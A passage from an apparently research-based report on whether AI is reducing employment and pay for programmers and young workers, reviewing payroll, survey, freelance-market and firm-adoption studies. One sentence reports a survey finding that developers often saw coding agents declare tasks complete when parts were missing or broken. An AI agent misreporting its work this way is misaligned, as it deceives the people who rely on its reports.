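The 19 percent gap is the difference between two groups of young workers, not the share who lost their jobs. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. If each group had 100 young workers in November 2022, the more exposed group would now have 89 and the less exposed group 110, and 89 is about 19 percent less than 110. Employment for the whole age group fell only about 2 percent, because growth in the less exposed occupations, where 43 percent of these workers started, offset most of the decline in the others (0.57 × −11 + 0.43 × 10 ≈ −2).

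The calculation can also count the same person twice. Suppose each group starts with 100 workers, and ten people who would have become programmers take less exposed jobs instead. The exposed group falls to 90 and the less exposed group rises to 110, a gap of 18 percent, although exposed occupations have lost only 10 percent of their workers. The 11 percent fall is therefore a better guide to how many exposed jobs young people have lost.

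Most of the gap opened before coding agents spread in late 2025. It reached 15 percent in the 32 months from November 2022 to July 2025, growing about half a point a month. It then grew slightly more slowly, adding 4 points in the next 11 months. Agents have not visibly sped it up so far, but they may still do so, since headcount responds slowly when firms adjust by hiring less.

ADP and the Stanford lab now publish the main figures every month. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports in her summary *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was down 4.3 percent from a year earlier in June 2026 and 3 percent in July, the 34th month in a row of year-over-year decline. Employment in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months.

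The October 2026 update breaks down the latest year's employment changes by sex. Among young women, employment fell 5.4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 3.6 percent in the least exposed fifth. Much of their recent loss therefore seems unrelated to AI exposure. Among young men, employment fell 3.1 percent in the most exposed fifth and rose 1.1 percent in the least exposed.

#### Software developers

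The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also publishes a series for software developers, who are in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Since November 2022, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20 percent. The number in the next-youngest groups has fallen modestly, and the number of older developers has grown.

Such a fall among the youngest developers would barely affect total developer employment. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of all workers in the lab's sample. If they make up the same share of developers, losing a fifth of them would lower the total by about 1.5 percent. The total could therefore keep growing while beginners found it much harder to find work.

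Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from courses and textbooks, more easily than the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge. Young workers' employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the relation is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

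#### What changed between versions

Earlier versions of the study led with smaller relative declines, 13 percent in data through July 2025 and then 16 percent in data through September. Those figures came from regressions that compared groups of workers within the same firm. If a firm cuts every group by 10 percent, such a regression attributes none of the cut to AI exposure. The 19 percent figure comes from a simple comparison without that adjustment, so the rise from 13 to 19 percent is partly due to the change of method. Under the new method, the gap grew from 15 to 19 percent.

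Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of the sample, and the researchers now also fill many of the gaps from the same worker's other records. With this change, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth is down 12 percent since November 2022, compared with 8 percent without it.

The within-firm estimates changed more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply their original rules for selecting firms to the new data, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations is less than half what they first reported and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth is about as large as before and still significant. The headline gap has grown, but the more demanding within-firm test now gives weaker results for the occupations where AI should matter most, including software development.

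Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, call the six facts descriptive patterns rather than causal estimates. They urge caution because the gap shrinks when they account for education, exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different paths before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

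### Coders of all ages

Crane and Soto study a different group, the 5.7 million US workers of any age in occupations where programming is an important skill. In the government's monthly household survey, coder employment grew about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and has grown about 1 percent a year since. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, growth fell from about 6 percent a year to roughly zero.

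Some of this slowdown happened because the industries that employ coders grew more slowly. To remove that part, Crane and Soto compare coder employment with their benchmark, which is based on coders keeping a constant share of each industry's jobs. They exclude coders when measuring each industry's growth so that a loss of coding jobs does not lower the benchmark.

By this measure, coder employment has grown about 3.2 points a year more slowly since ChatGPT than before it. The estimate is 3.0 points excluding the pandemic and 4.4 excluding 2022 and 2023. Before ChatGPT, coder employment was already growing about 1 point a year more slowly than the benchmark, so the gap since then has been about 4 points a year.

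Over three years, a slowdown of 3 points a year adds up to about 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs, because many of the people who would have held them probably found other work, and AI may have raised the demand for labor elsewhere. They also convert an earlier ADP estimate into about 475,000 lost jobs. The similarity means little, because the ADP figure covers young people in all highly exposed occupations, while theirs covers coders of every age.

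#### Checks on earlier occupations

Crane and Soto tested the method on occupations whose histories economists know well, using data from 1980 to 2012. Employment of telephone operators and bookkeepers, whose work new technology took over, fell far behind the growth of their industries. The number of textile sewing machine operators fell mostly along with their industry, as imports replaced domestic production. Employment of petroleum and mining engineers fell and later recovered with the oil industry. The number of paralegals grew much faster than their industries did. In each case, the method separates changes in the industry from changes in the occupation much as a historian would.

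Bank tellers are the most useful comparison for programmers. Cash machines took over much of tellers' work, and banks employed far fewer tellers than they would have if tellers had kept their share of bank staff. But the number of tellers stayed roughly flat, because cheaper branches and changes in regulation led banks to open more branches. The method measures only the shortfall relative to that share, so a similar shortfall for coders could appear even if AI left the total number of coding jobs unchanged or raised it.

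### What official counts show

Official headcounts show slow but positive growth, consistent with Crane and Soto. Between the May 2024 and May 2025 employer surveys, the number of software developers rose by 2 percent and the number of computer programmers fell by 16 percent. Because there are about 18 times as many developers, the two occupations together grew by about 1 percent.

Bessen reports over 400,000 more software developers since November 2022, whereas growth of 1 percent a year in Crane and Soto's wider group would have added only about 200,000 jobs over the same period. If both are right, the other coder occupations in that group lost about 200,000 jobs, but some of those workers may only have been reclassified as developers.

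Counts by industry show a sharper turn. Crane and Soto calculated these annual growth rates from the government's monthly survey of employers.

| Industry | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% |
| Software publishing | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |

Computer systems design, which includes much contract software work, employs more than 30 percent of all coders. The industry's employment counts cover all its workers, including salespeople and managers, so they reflect a slump in the software business as well as any change in demand for programmers.

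#### Young workers in government data

The Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a much smaller gap in young workers' employment growth than the ADP records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two for 2022 to 2024. In the survey, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the ADP sample, the difference was 13.2 points.

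The survey and the ADP records agree closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21.3 and 23.1 points respectively. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed occupations did much better in the survey. A Census Bureau revision of its population estimates may explain part of the difference. Since computer systems design is a professional service, the ADP records are probably more reliable for young programmers than for young workers in general.

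The ADP sample also leaves out new firms, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues include only firms with records for the whole period. It overrepresents large firms, and its employment grew 6.3 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 3.1 percent for all US nonfarm payrolls. If startups have hired young programmers whom large companies no longer want, these records would not include those jobs.

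Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government administrative data on hiring by age and industry. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Tucker finds that early-career hiring fell in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the decline may have begun earlier. The speed of the drop is a reason to doubt that AI caused it, because Crane and Soto consider it unlikely that many firms changed their employment policies at once. The data group people by industry, so a bank's young programmers are counted with its young tellers. Tucker's results therefore support the general pattern for young workers but don't show what happened to programmers.

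The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, found little relationship between AI exposure and overall employment in the monthly household survey. This is compatible with the ADP results, which also show little change for all ages combined. The household survey covers too few young people in each occupation for researchers to conclude much about them.

### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect, such as the share of workers with a college degree. If AI exposure no longer predicted employment in such a comparison, the other factor might be the real cause. The table shows how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms with ADP records since 2018.

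| Adjustment | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | Yes |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | Yes |
| Share of job postings offering remote or hybrid work | 15.2 | Yes |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | No |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | 8.0 | No |

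#### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that take years to earn money, including much new software.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others, while construction, which is very sensitive, has low exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity does not change the gap, which kept widening after rates peaked. Crane and Soto's benchmark also removes any industry-wide effect of interest rates.

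The weak point is the measure of sensitivity to interest rates, which comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, add that the measure does not distinguish young workers from older ones. Interest rates are an unlikely explanation for the pattern across all occupations, but they may well have reduced hiring at software companies that depended on cheap borrowing.

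#### Too much hiring in 2021 and 2022

Technology companies hired rapidly during the pandemic, and some of the later weakness may be a correction. Crane and Soto find good industry-level evidence for this. Industries that grew quickly before the pandemic generally kept growing afterwards, but more slowly. Employment in the industries with many coders fits that pattern, so AI isn't needed to explain their slump.

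Job cuts after overhiring could explain why programmers have become a smaller share of an industry's staff only if companies had hired too many programmers in particular. The result would then look the same as replacement by AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation in the ADP data by removing computer occupations, which left the gap almost unchanged, and by removing technology firms, which reduced it from 19.3 to 16.6 points in a slightly different sample. Customer service representatives show much the same age pattern as developers. This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond technology. It doesn't show why young programmers lost jobs, because the test leaves them out. They attribute the steep fall among young developers to several factors.

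Any hiring slowdown also hurts young people most, because they still need to be hired while older workers already have jobs. The age pattern is therefore weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it may seem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that occupations more exposed to AI also fell behind among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, two groups in which people in more and less exposed occupations start work at more similar ages.

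#### The tax treatment of software

Until 2022, US companies could deduct the full cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. From then on, a 2017 law required them to spread the deduction for domestic work over five years. Under that rule, a company that earned $10 million and spent all of it on developers made no profit, but it could deduct at most $2 million that year, so it owed tax on at least $8 million. This made developers more expensive to employ for a reason unrelated to AI.

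This explanation is harder to dismiss than interest rates because the law raised the cost of developers but not of most other staff, so Crane and Soto's benchmark does not remove its effect. They point out that growth in coder employment also slowed by about 3 points a year in industries with few coders, where the law should matter less. This is only a partial answer because a bank that writes its own software faces the same rule. Studies disagree about whether the law led companies to cut research spending. Its effect on programmers' jobs remains uncertain, but it cannot explain job losses among young customer service workers.

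#### Offshoring

US firms may have moved programming work to cheaper countries. In the ADP data, young workers have also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that cannot be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Those jobs are hard to move abroad, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that offshoring is not the only cause. But programmers can work from anywhere, so this evidence does not show how much offshoring has affected them.

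Crane and Soto's method does not rule out offshoring either. Their historical examples include data entry keyers, whose employment fell behind that of their industries from the 1990s, possibly because of the internet and offshoring. Those industries mostly stayed in the United States and moved only some jobs abroad. If firms did the same with programming jobs, that would produce the gap that Crane and Soto find. Neither the ADP records nor the household survey covers programmers in other countries, so offshoring remains one of the least tested explanations for the trends in programmer employment.

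#### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found that junior workers' share of new hires fell in jobs exposed to AI, but that the spread of remote work could explain the decline. Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn less away from experienced colleagues.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on ADP data and got the opposite result. With both factors in the same regression, AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of hires, but remote work did not. From 2019 to 2025, the junior share fell 1.5 percentage points more in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI than in a typical occupation. However, 0.6 points of that difference had already appeared in 2022.

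Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and defined juniors by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and defined them by age. Either difference could explain why their findings disagree. The effects of AI and remote work are especially hard to separate for programmers, because their work is both highly exposed to AI and easy to do from home.

#### More graduates, or less prepared ones

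More computer science graduates would make it harder for each to find a job. If a firm hires 100 programmers and the number of applicants rises from 200 to 400, the share hired falls from half to a quarter. But the firm still hires 100 people, and it might hire more if competition for jobs lowered starting pay. Extra graduates can therefore explain high unemployment among young programmers but not a fall in the number who have jobs. A smaller supply of graduates could reduce employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this possibility for developers because young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' for a time.

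Graduates may also be less prepared than they used to be, since the pandemic disrupted their education. That could explain part of the gap, because occupations more exposed to AI tend to employ more graduates. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls from 17.9 to 9.1 points. In occupations where over 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment has declined by similar amounts whether AI exposure is high or low.

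They reply that AI may be best at replacing the knowledge people acquire through formal education. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the true figure could lie anywhere between 9 and 18 points. They also reply that exposure still separates growing from shrinking occupations among jobs that few graduates do, which disrupted college education cannot explain. Education is still the most serious challenge to the ADP results, because adjusting for it makes the gap statistically uncertain.

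#### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose about 13 points from 2018–2019 to mid-2020, early in the pandemic. It has since fallen about 30 points. By November 2022 it was back at about its earlier level, so 13 points of the fall reversed the boom and 17 came afterwards. They argue that a correction should have stopped at the old level, but the decline continued for more than three years.

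Yet the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. It averaged about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022 and about 0.4 points a month from then to June 2026. AI may have become the cause just as the reversal of the pandemic boom ended, or something else may have driven a single decline since 2020.

Crane and Soto face the same difficulty with coders. They tested for sudden changes in the gap between coder employment and their benchmark, and found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. They suspect that the test merges the end of the pandemic with a later effect of AI, because the gap does not widen much until mid-2024.

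Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar date in the ADP data when they compare workers within the same firm. In their February 2026 analysis, the decline among the most exposed young workers becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other causes. A start in 2024 fits a gradual response to improving chatbots and coding assistants better than an immediate response to ChatGPT, though the weaker within-firm estimates in the August revision make the date less certain.

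## What do wages and hours show?

Weak programmer employment could mean that firms want fewer programmers or that fewer people qualify for the work. Pay helps to tell which, because the first should lower pay for people with the same experience and the second should raise it. In ADP's payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has changed much less than employment. Either the change in demand is small, or pay has not caught up with it.

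### Why pay reacts late

Employers rarely cut the salaries of people they keep. A firm that needs fewer programmers usually hires fewer, gives smaller raises and offers recruits lower salaries. Suppose recruits make up 10 percent of a firm's programmers each year, and the firm now offers them 10 percent less. After a year, average pay is only 1 percent lower than it would have been, which is easy to miss among normal yearly changes.

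Base salary also leaves out part of what programmers earn. Many technology companies pay partly in shares, so a company can reduce total pay by granting fewer shares without cutting salaries. A rising share price can also raise total pay while the company hires less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes overtime, severance and many bonuses from its employer survey, and does not list shares among the kinds of pay it counts.

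When the share of juniors shrinks, average pay can rise despite a pay cut. A firm with 30 juniors earning $90,000 and 70 seniors earning $160,000 pays an average of $139,000. If 10 juniors leave, the average rises to about $144,400. If the firm then cuts everyone's pay by 3 percent, the average is still about $140,100, more than at the start.

### Official pay figures

US government data show small raises for both official occupations in the latest year.

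| Occupation | Median pay, May 2024 | Median pay, May 2025 | Change | Mean pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $133,080 | $135,980 | +2.2% | $148,100 |
| Computer programmers | $98,670 | about $100,400 | +1.7% | $105,170 |

*The 2025 median for computer programmers is the hourly figure, $48.26, multiplied by 2,080 hours.*

Consumer prices rose about 2.4 percent over the same 12 months, so pay roughly kept up with inflation or fell slightly behind. The number of computer programmers fell 16 percent that year, and programmers did not get larger raises than developers. This is weak evidence against the accounting-clerk path, in which an occupation shrinks while its remaining members earn more.

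One year of these data is limited evidence, however, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates figures from earlier survey rounds using estimated pay growth. A sudden change in programmers' pay might therefore appear only gradually.

### Lower pay for new hires

In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) find clearer signs of weakness. They used exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues to compare occupations in industries such as information, finance and professional services. By 2025, inflation-adjusted pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9 percent relative to those at the 10th percentile. They found no detectable difference in employment.

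The gap is wider for new jobs, as one would expect if employers protect the salaries of existing staff. By 2026, pay in job advertisements had fallen 8.7 percent and starting pay 10.8 percent, again comparing the 90th percentile with the 10th. The advertised figures come directly from employers, but the starting figures are partly estimates that the data company Revelio builds from advertisements, visa applications, a household survey and salaries people report online.

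Wages fell by about 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level positions, while the estimate for senior positions was not statistically significant. Wages also fell for juniors over 40, so the effect is not confined to recent graduates. Changes in workers' education and experience do not explain the fall. The annual rate at which people in exposed occupations moved directly to another employer also fell, by 2.8 percentage points, or 29 percent. They did not stop working more often. Azar and colleagues conclude that exposed workers have fewer alternatives, which lets employers hold down their pay.

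These declines are relative to less exposed jobs, which in this sample include business support work such as cleaning and security, where pay may have risen after the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI. Azar and colleagues can partly address this problem with Revelio's data, because their results hold when they compare the same occupation across firms and cities. They cannot run that check on the official data, where everyone in an occupation has the same exposure.

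Azar and colleagues find lower pay and stable employment, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find fewer young workers and stable base pay. Weaker demand for junior workers could produce either pattern, depending on how much starting pay falls. The two studies also cover different industries and employers, and neither pay result is specific to programmers.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly about their AI use instead of relying on exposure scores, which only indicate who might use it. In late 2023 and late 2024, they surveyed workers in 11 exposed Danish occupations, including software developers, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. Statistics Denmark matched each respondent to monthly tax-based records of earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

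Denmark is a good place to study this question because its firms can hire and fire about as easily as US firms, its workers have adopted generative AI at rates similar to those in the United States, and most workers in these occupations negotiate pay every year.

Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, comparing chatbot adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's release. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4 percent more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT, so researchers with only the later data could have mistaken them for an effect of AI.

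Since the release, earnings and recorded hours have moved almost identically in the two groups. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Pay did not change even for people who used chatbots daily, or who said the tools saved them more than an hour a day. It also did not change significantly in any single occupation, but those estimates are less precise, so a modest effect on software developers remains possible.

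The same comparison between workplaces gave similar results. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by no more than 2 percent relative to others. Young workers' share of jobs in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 8 percent, but chatbot adoption explains little of this decline. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the largest fall consistent with the data is a third of a point at each. Chatbots could therefore account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of the decline.

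The comparison would miss an effect that reached both adopters and non-adopters, such as employers everywhere hiring less in anticipation of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects on pay are small. Among people who did not use chatbots, 99.5 percent said AI had not affected their earnings, and the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark held steady at 20 percent.

Work changed much more than pay. About 8 percent of chatbot users took on entirely new tasks where employers did not promote the tools, and about 17 percent did where employers promoted them. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or its compliance with rules, and 26 percent involved fitting AI into existing work. Software developers, for example, described adjusting coding assistants to their own projects. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect new tasks of this kind to support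 the demand for labor.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, often into higher-paying jobs. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but too few people switched to raise the average.

The study is strong evidence that chatbots barely changed pay or recorded hours in Denmark over two years. It offers little evidence about agents, because its records end two months before Anthropic launched Claude Code.

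### Where the saved time goes

Recorded hours are a poor measure of how long salaried people work. Employers that pay fixed salaries have little reason to track hours, and their records may only list the hours in the contract. If a programmer with a 40-hour contract starts working 45 hours, or finishes in 35, the record may still show 40. Time diaries, work logs and surveys can detect such changes.

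In surveys, many people say AI saves them time. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a March 2026 survey of all kinds of workers, 31 percent of recent users said AI had saved them one to two hours that week. Another 15 percent reported saving more than four hours, 10 percent reported no saving, and 3 percent said they had lost time by using it.

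Engineers report larger savings, but they don't necessarily work fewer hours as a result. In the survey behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), technical staff reported saving a median of nine hours in the past week. When asked for work they had done only because a coding agent existed, 44 people gave a substantive answer, and only one described work that would have happened anyway, more slowly. The others had, for example, explored unfamiliar code or done tasks they would otherwise have put off. If an engineer uses an agent to finish a ten-hour job in one hour, they may report saving nine hours, even if nobody would have done the job by hand and they gained no free time.

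The tools also create work for others. In the same survey, 55 percent of those who answered had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. The question about saved hours did not count these hours. Supervising agents also takes effort. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83 percent of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 41 percent often saw agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

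In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85 percent of chatbot users spent saved time on other tasks, while fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. Records of developers' activity are consistent with this. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which Hoffmann and colleagues compared developers just above and just below the cutoff for free access to GitHub Copilot, using data on 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. Those with access did more coding and less project management. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combined a survey with logs from programmers' editing software. More than half of respondents said they spent less time coding, yet the number of characters that AI users typed grew by an average of 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. People who were already getting busier may have been more likely to adopt AI, so the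 tools may not have caused the whole difference.

#### Longer days

The most detailed record of working time comes from the software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output. He and his colleagues found that developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1. The span between their first and last activity each day grew by about 40 minutes, and the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the added pull requests, so most of the increase came from developers producing more per day.

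Timestamps make the longer days look longer than they are, because an agent can submit code while its user is having dinner. They are even less reliable on public projects, where many people program in their spare time. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits containing AI-written code on these projects were slightly more likely to fall outside working hours.

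Time diaries avoid this problem because people write down what they did. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Moving to a highly exposed job was associated with 3.5 more hours of work a week, according to Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025). Jiang and colleagues suggest that people work longer because AI makes an hour of work more valuable, helps employers monitor staff and leaves workers with worse alternatives. Azar and colleagues report a drop in job moves, which is consistent with worse alternatives. But the diaries end before agents were common, and people who move into exposed jobs may work longer for other reasons, such as a promotion.

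Hours worked by people are also becoming a less complete measure of a firm's work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that on June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran the company's Codex agents for a total of 2.5 hours. For the top 1 percent, the total was about 71 hours in an average day, because each person ran several agents at once. A firm could replace some of its programmers with agents while the rest worked the same hours as before.

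### Freelance markets

Freelance work avoids many of these delays. A client who no longer needs a freelancer just stops hiring, and each new job has a new price. Freelance programmers also do more of the small, self-contained jobs that agents can take over most easily than employees do. A fall in freelance work may therefore be an early signal, but it probably overstates what will happen to employees.

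*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that freelance postings for software and web development fell 21 percent soon after ChatGPT appeared. The remaining jobs were more complex and better paid, which is what we would expect if clients had stopped paying for the simplest work.

#### Spending on freelancers and on AI

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) measures what firms spent on online labor marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and on two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses records from Ramp, Stevens's employer, which handles other firms' card payments and bills. From the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. The rise is more than five times the fall, so most of the AI spending cannot have come from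 freelance budgets.

Stevens estimated how much AI spending replaced each dollar of freelance work by comparing firms that had relied heavily on marketplaces in spring 2022 with firms that had relied on them little. By late 2025, firms that had spent at least three-quarters of their money on marketplaces had cut that share by about 15 percentage points and raised their AI share by 0.8 points, both relative to the least reliant firms. From these changes, Stevens estimates that these firms spent an extra $0.03 on AI for each $1 they cut from freelance work. The estimate is $0.30 for firms that had spent between half and three-quarters of their money on marketplaces.

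The tenfold difference between the groups makes both numbers unreliable. The first number is also hard to reconcile with the other results, since 0.8 ÷ 15 is about $0.05 and Stevens's stated saving of 20 to 25 times implies $0.04 to $0.05. The estimate leaves out AI bought from Google or Microsoft and the cost of staff who set up and check the tools. It is also not an elasticity of substitution, because it does not measure how firms respond when the price of AI changes.

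A more serious problem is that the drop in freelance spending may have causes other than AI. A firm that spends 75% of its money on freelancers in one quarter may be working on an unusual project, and that share would fall afterward even without AI. Stevens notes that this group's share was already significantly higher in late 2021 than in early 2022. If AI caused only a third of the decline, firms would have spent $0.09 on AI for each dollar of freelance spending it replaced. The data also cover every kind of freelance work, including writing and design, and end just as agents began to spread.

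#### Prices and hours on Upwork

More recent data from Upwork suggest that clients are changing what they buy. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI and Upwork, compared job posts from the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Web development's share of all posts fell by 1.98 percentage points and that of small scripts and utilities by 0.35 points, while mobile development gained 2.27 points and software testing 0.58 points. Together, the four categories gained about half a point. The gain in mobile work fits the surge of new apps in Apple's App Store, though the data do not show who made those apps. Shares also cannot show whether the total number of programming jobs rose or fell.

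Chin and colleagues also compared posts that involve AI, such as building a chatbot or correcting AI's output, with other posts in the same category and month. Fixed budgets were about 52 percent larger for AI-related work. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days of a contract. Clients seem to be buying larger projects at about the same hourly rate. This suggests that AI augments freelancers who do AI-related work, but it does not show what happened to those whose jobs clients now do themselves.

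The price of a job can also fall while the hourly rate stays the same. Interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) suggest that clients who use the same AI tools expect to pay for fewer hours. If a freelancer charges $40 an hour and AI cuts a 10-hour job to five hours, the client pays $200 instead of $400. The freelancer's income then falls unless clients order at least twice as many jobs, which again depends on the elasticity of demand.

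## What happens to hiring at firms that adopt AI coding tools?

Payroll records and job postings for whole occupations rarely show which employers use AI. Studies of individual firms can, but they face selection into adoption, because firms that adopt early already differ from the rest.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, compared 5,414 multinational firms that used GitHub to manage their code before January 2023, when GitHub began selling its Copilot assistant to large companies. These firms employ about 38 percent of the US programming workforce, and 62 percent of the firms had bought Copilot by June 2025. The table compares those buyers with the other firms before the launch.

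| | Firms that later bought Copilot | Firms that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of staff | 10,754 | 4,218 |
| Technical share of staff | 14.2% | 10.1% |
| Junior share of staff | 57.7% | 62.8% |
| New hires per month, as a share of staff | 2.80% | 2.15% |
| Growth in staff, September 2021 to September 2022 | 10.5% | 5.4% |
| Growth in software engineers, same period | 15.6% | 9.6% |

The future buyers were growing about twice as fast as the other firms before the product went on sale. A simple comparison can therefore make earlier growth look like an effect of AI, and it can even give opposite results for the same firms. After ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at the future buyers fell about 10 percent relative to the other firms, but their technical headcount rose about 7 percent.

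After a firm adopts AI, its hiring can fall and its headcount can rise even if AI affects neither. Suppose two firms each start 2021 with 100 programmers and lose 10 a year. One hires 10 a year and stays at 100. The other hires 30 in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 10 in 2023, ending those years with 120, 130 and 130 programmers. If the second firm adopts AI at the start of 2023, its hiring falls from an average of 25 a year before adoption to 10 after, while its headcount rises from an average of 125 to 130. Comparing the two firms would make AI appear to cut or create jobs, depending on whether the comparison used hiring or headcount.

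### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the dates of firms' GitHub contract reviews, which made firms adopt Copilot earlier or later for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. At large companies, lawyers, security staff and budget managers must approve each new product, and bringing them together takes effort. They already meet about once a year to review the company's GitHub contract, which makes it easier to approve Copilot then. GitHub and its customers had scheduled the 2023 reviews before Copilot went on sale to companies. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy chance to buy Copilot months before a firm with a review in October.

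The review dates affected purchases. Among firms without Copilot, about 4 percent bought it in each month before their review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. The dates were not completely random, because GitHub's sales teams had originally signed their biggest customers early in the calendar year. Firms with early reviews were larger, but they resembled the others in hiring rates, recent growth and the makeup of their staff. Allowing for separate trends by firm size and industry barely changed the results.

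Raymond and Dillon then compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs. They took hiring data from Revelio, which builds employment histories from online profiles, such as LinkedIn's. Technical hiring began to fall about five months after a review. At twelve months it was 7.6 percent lower than at firms still waiting, a statistically significant difference. The number of technical workers who left did not change significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than about 12 percent.

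The drop in hiring looks like a fall in demand for workers. Firms also advertised 14 percent fewer technical jobs, and each advertisement stayed up about as long as before. If adopters had wanted as many people but struggled to find them, for example because they now looked for rare AI skills, jobs would have taken longer to fill.

### From 7 percent to 29 percent

The 7.6 percent is an average over all firms that reached a review, most of which either would have bought Copilot anyway or did not buy it even after the review. To estimate Copilot's effect on hiring at firms that adopted it because of a review, Raymond and Dillon divided the change in hiring by the change in adoption.

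In their quarterly data, firms four quarters past a review were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting. Their technical hiring was lower by 0.073 in logarithms, which is about 7 percent. If reviews affect hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, then the whole difference comes from that 21.5 percent of firms, and the effect on them is

−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340

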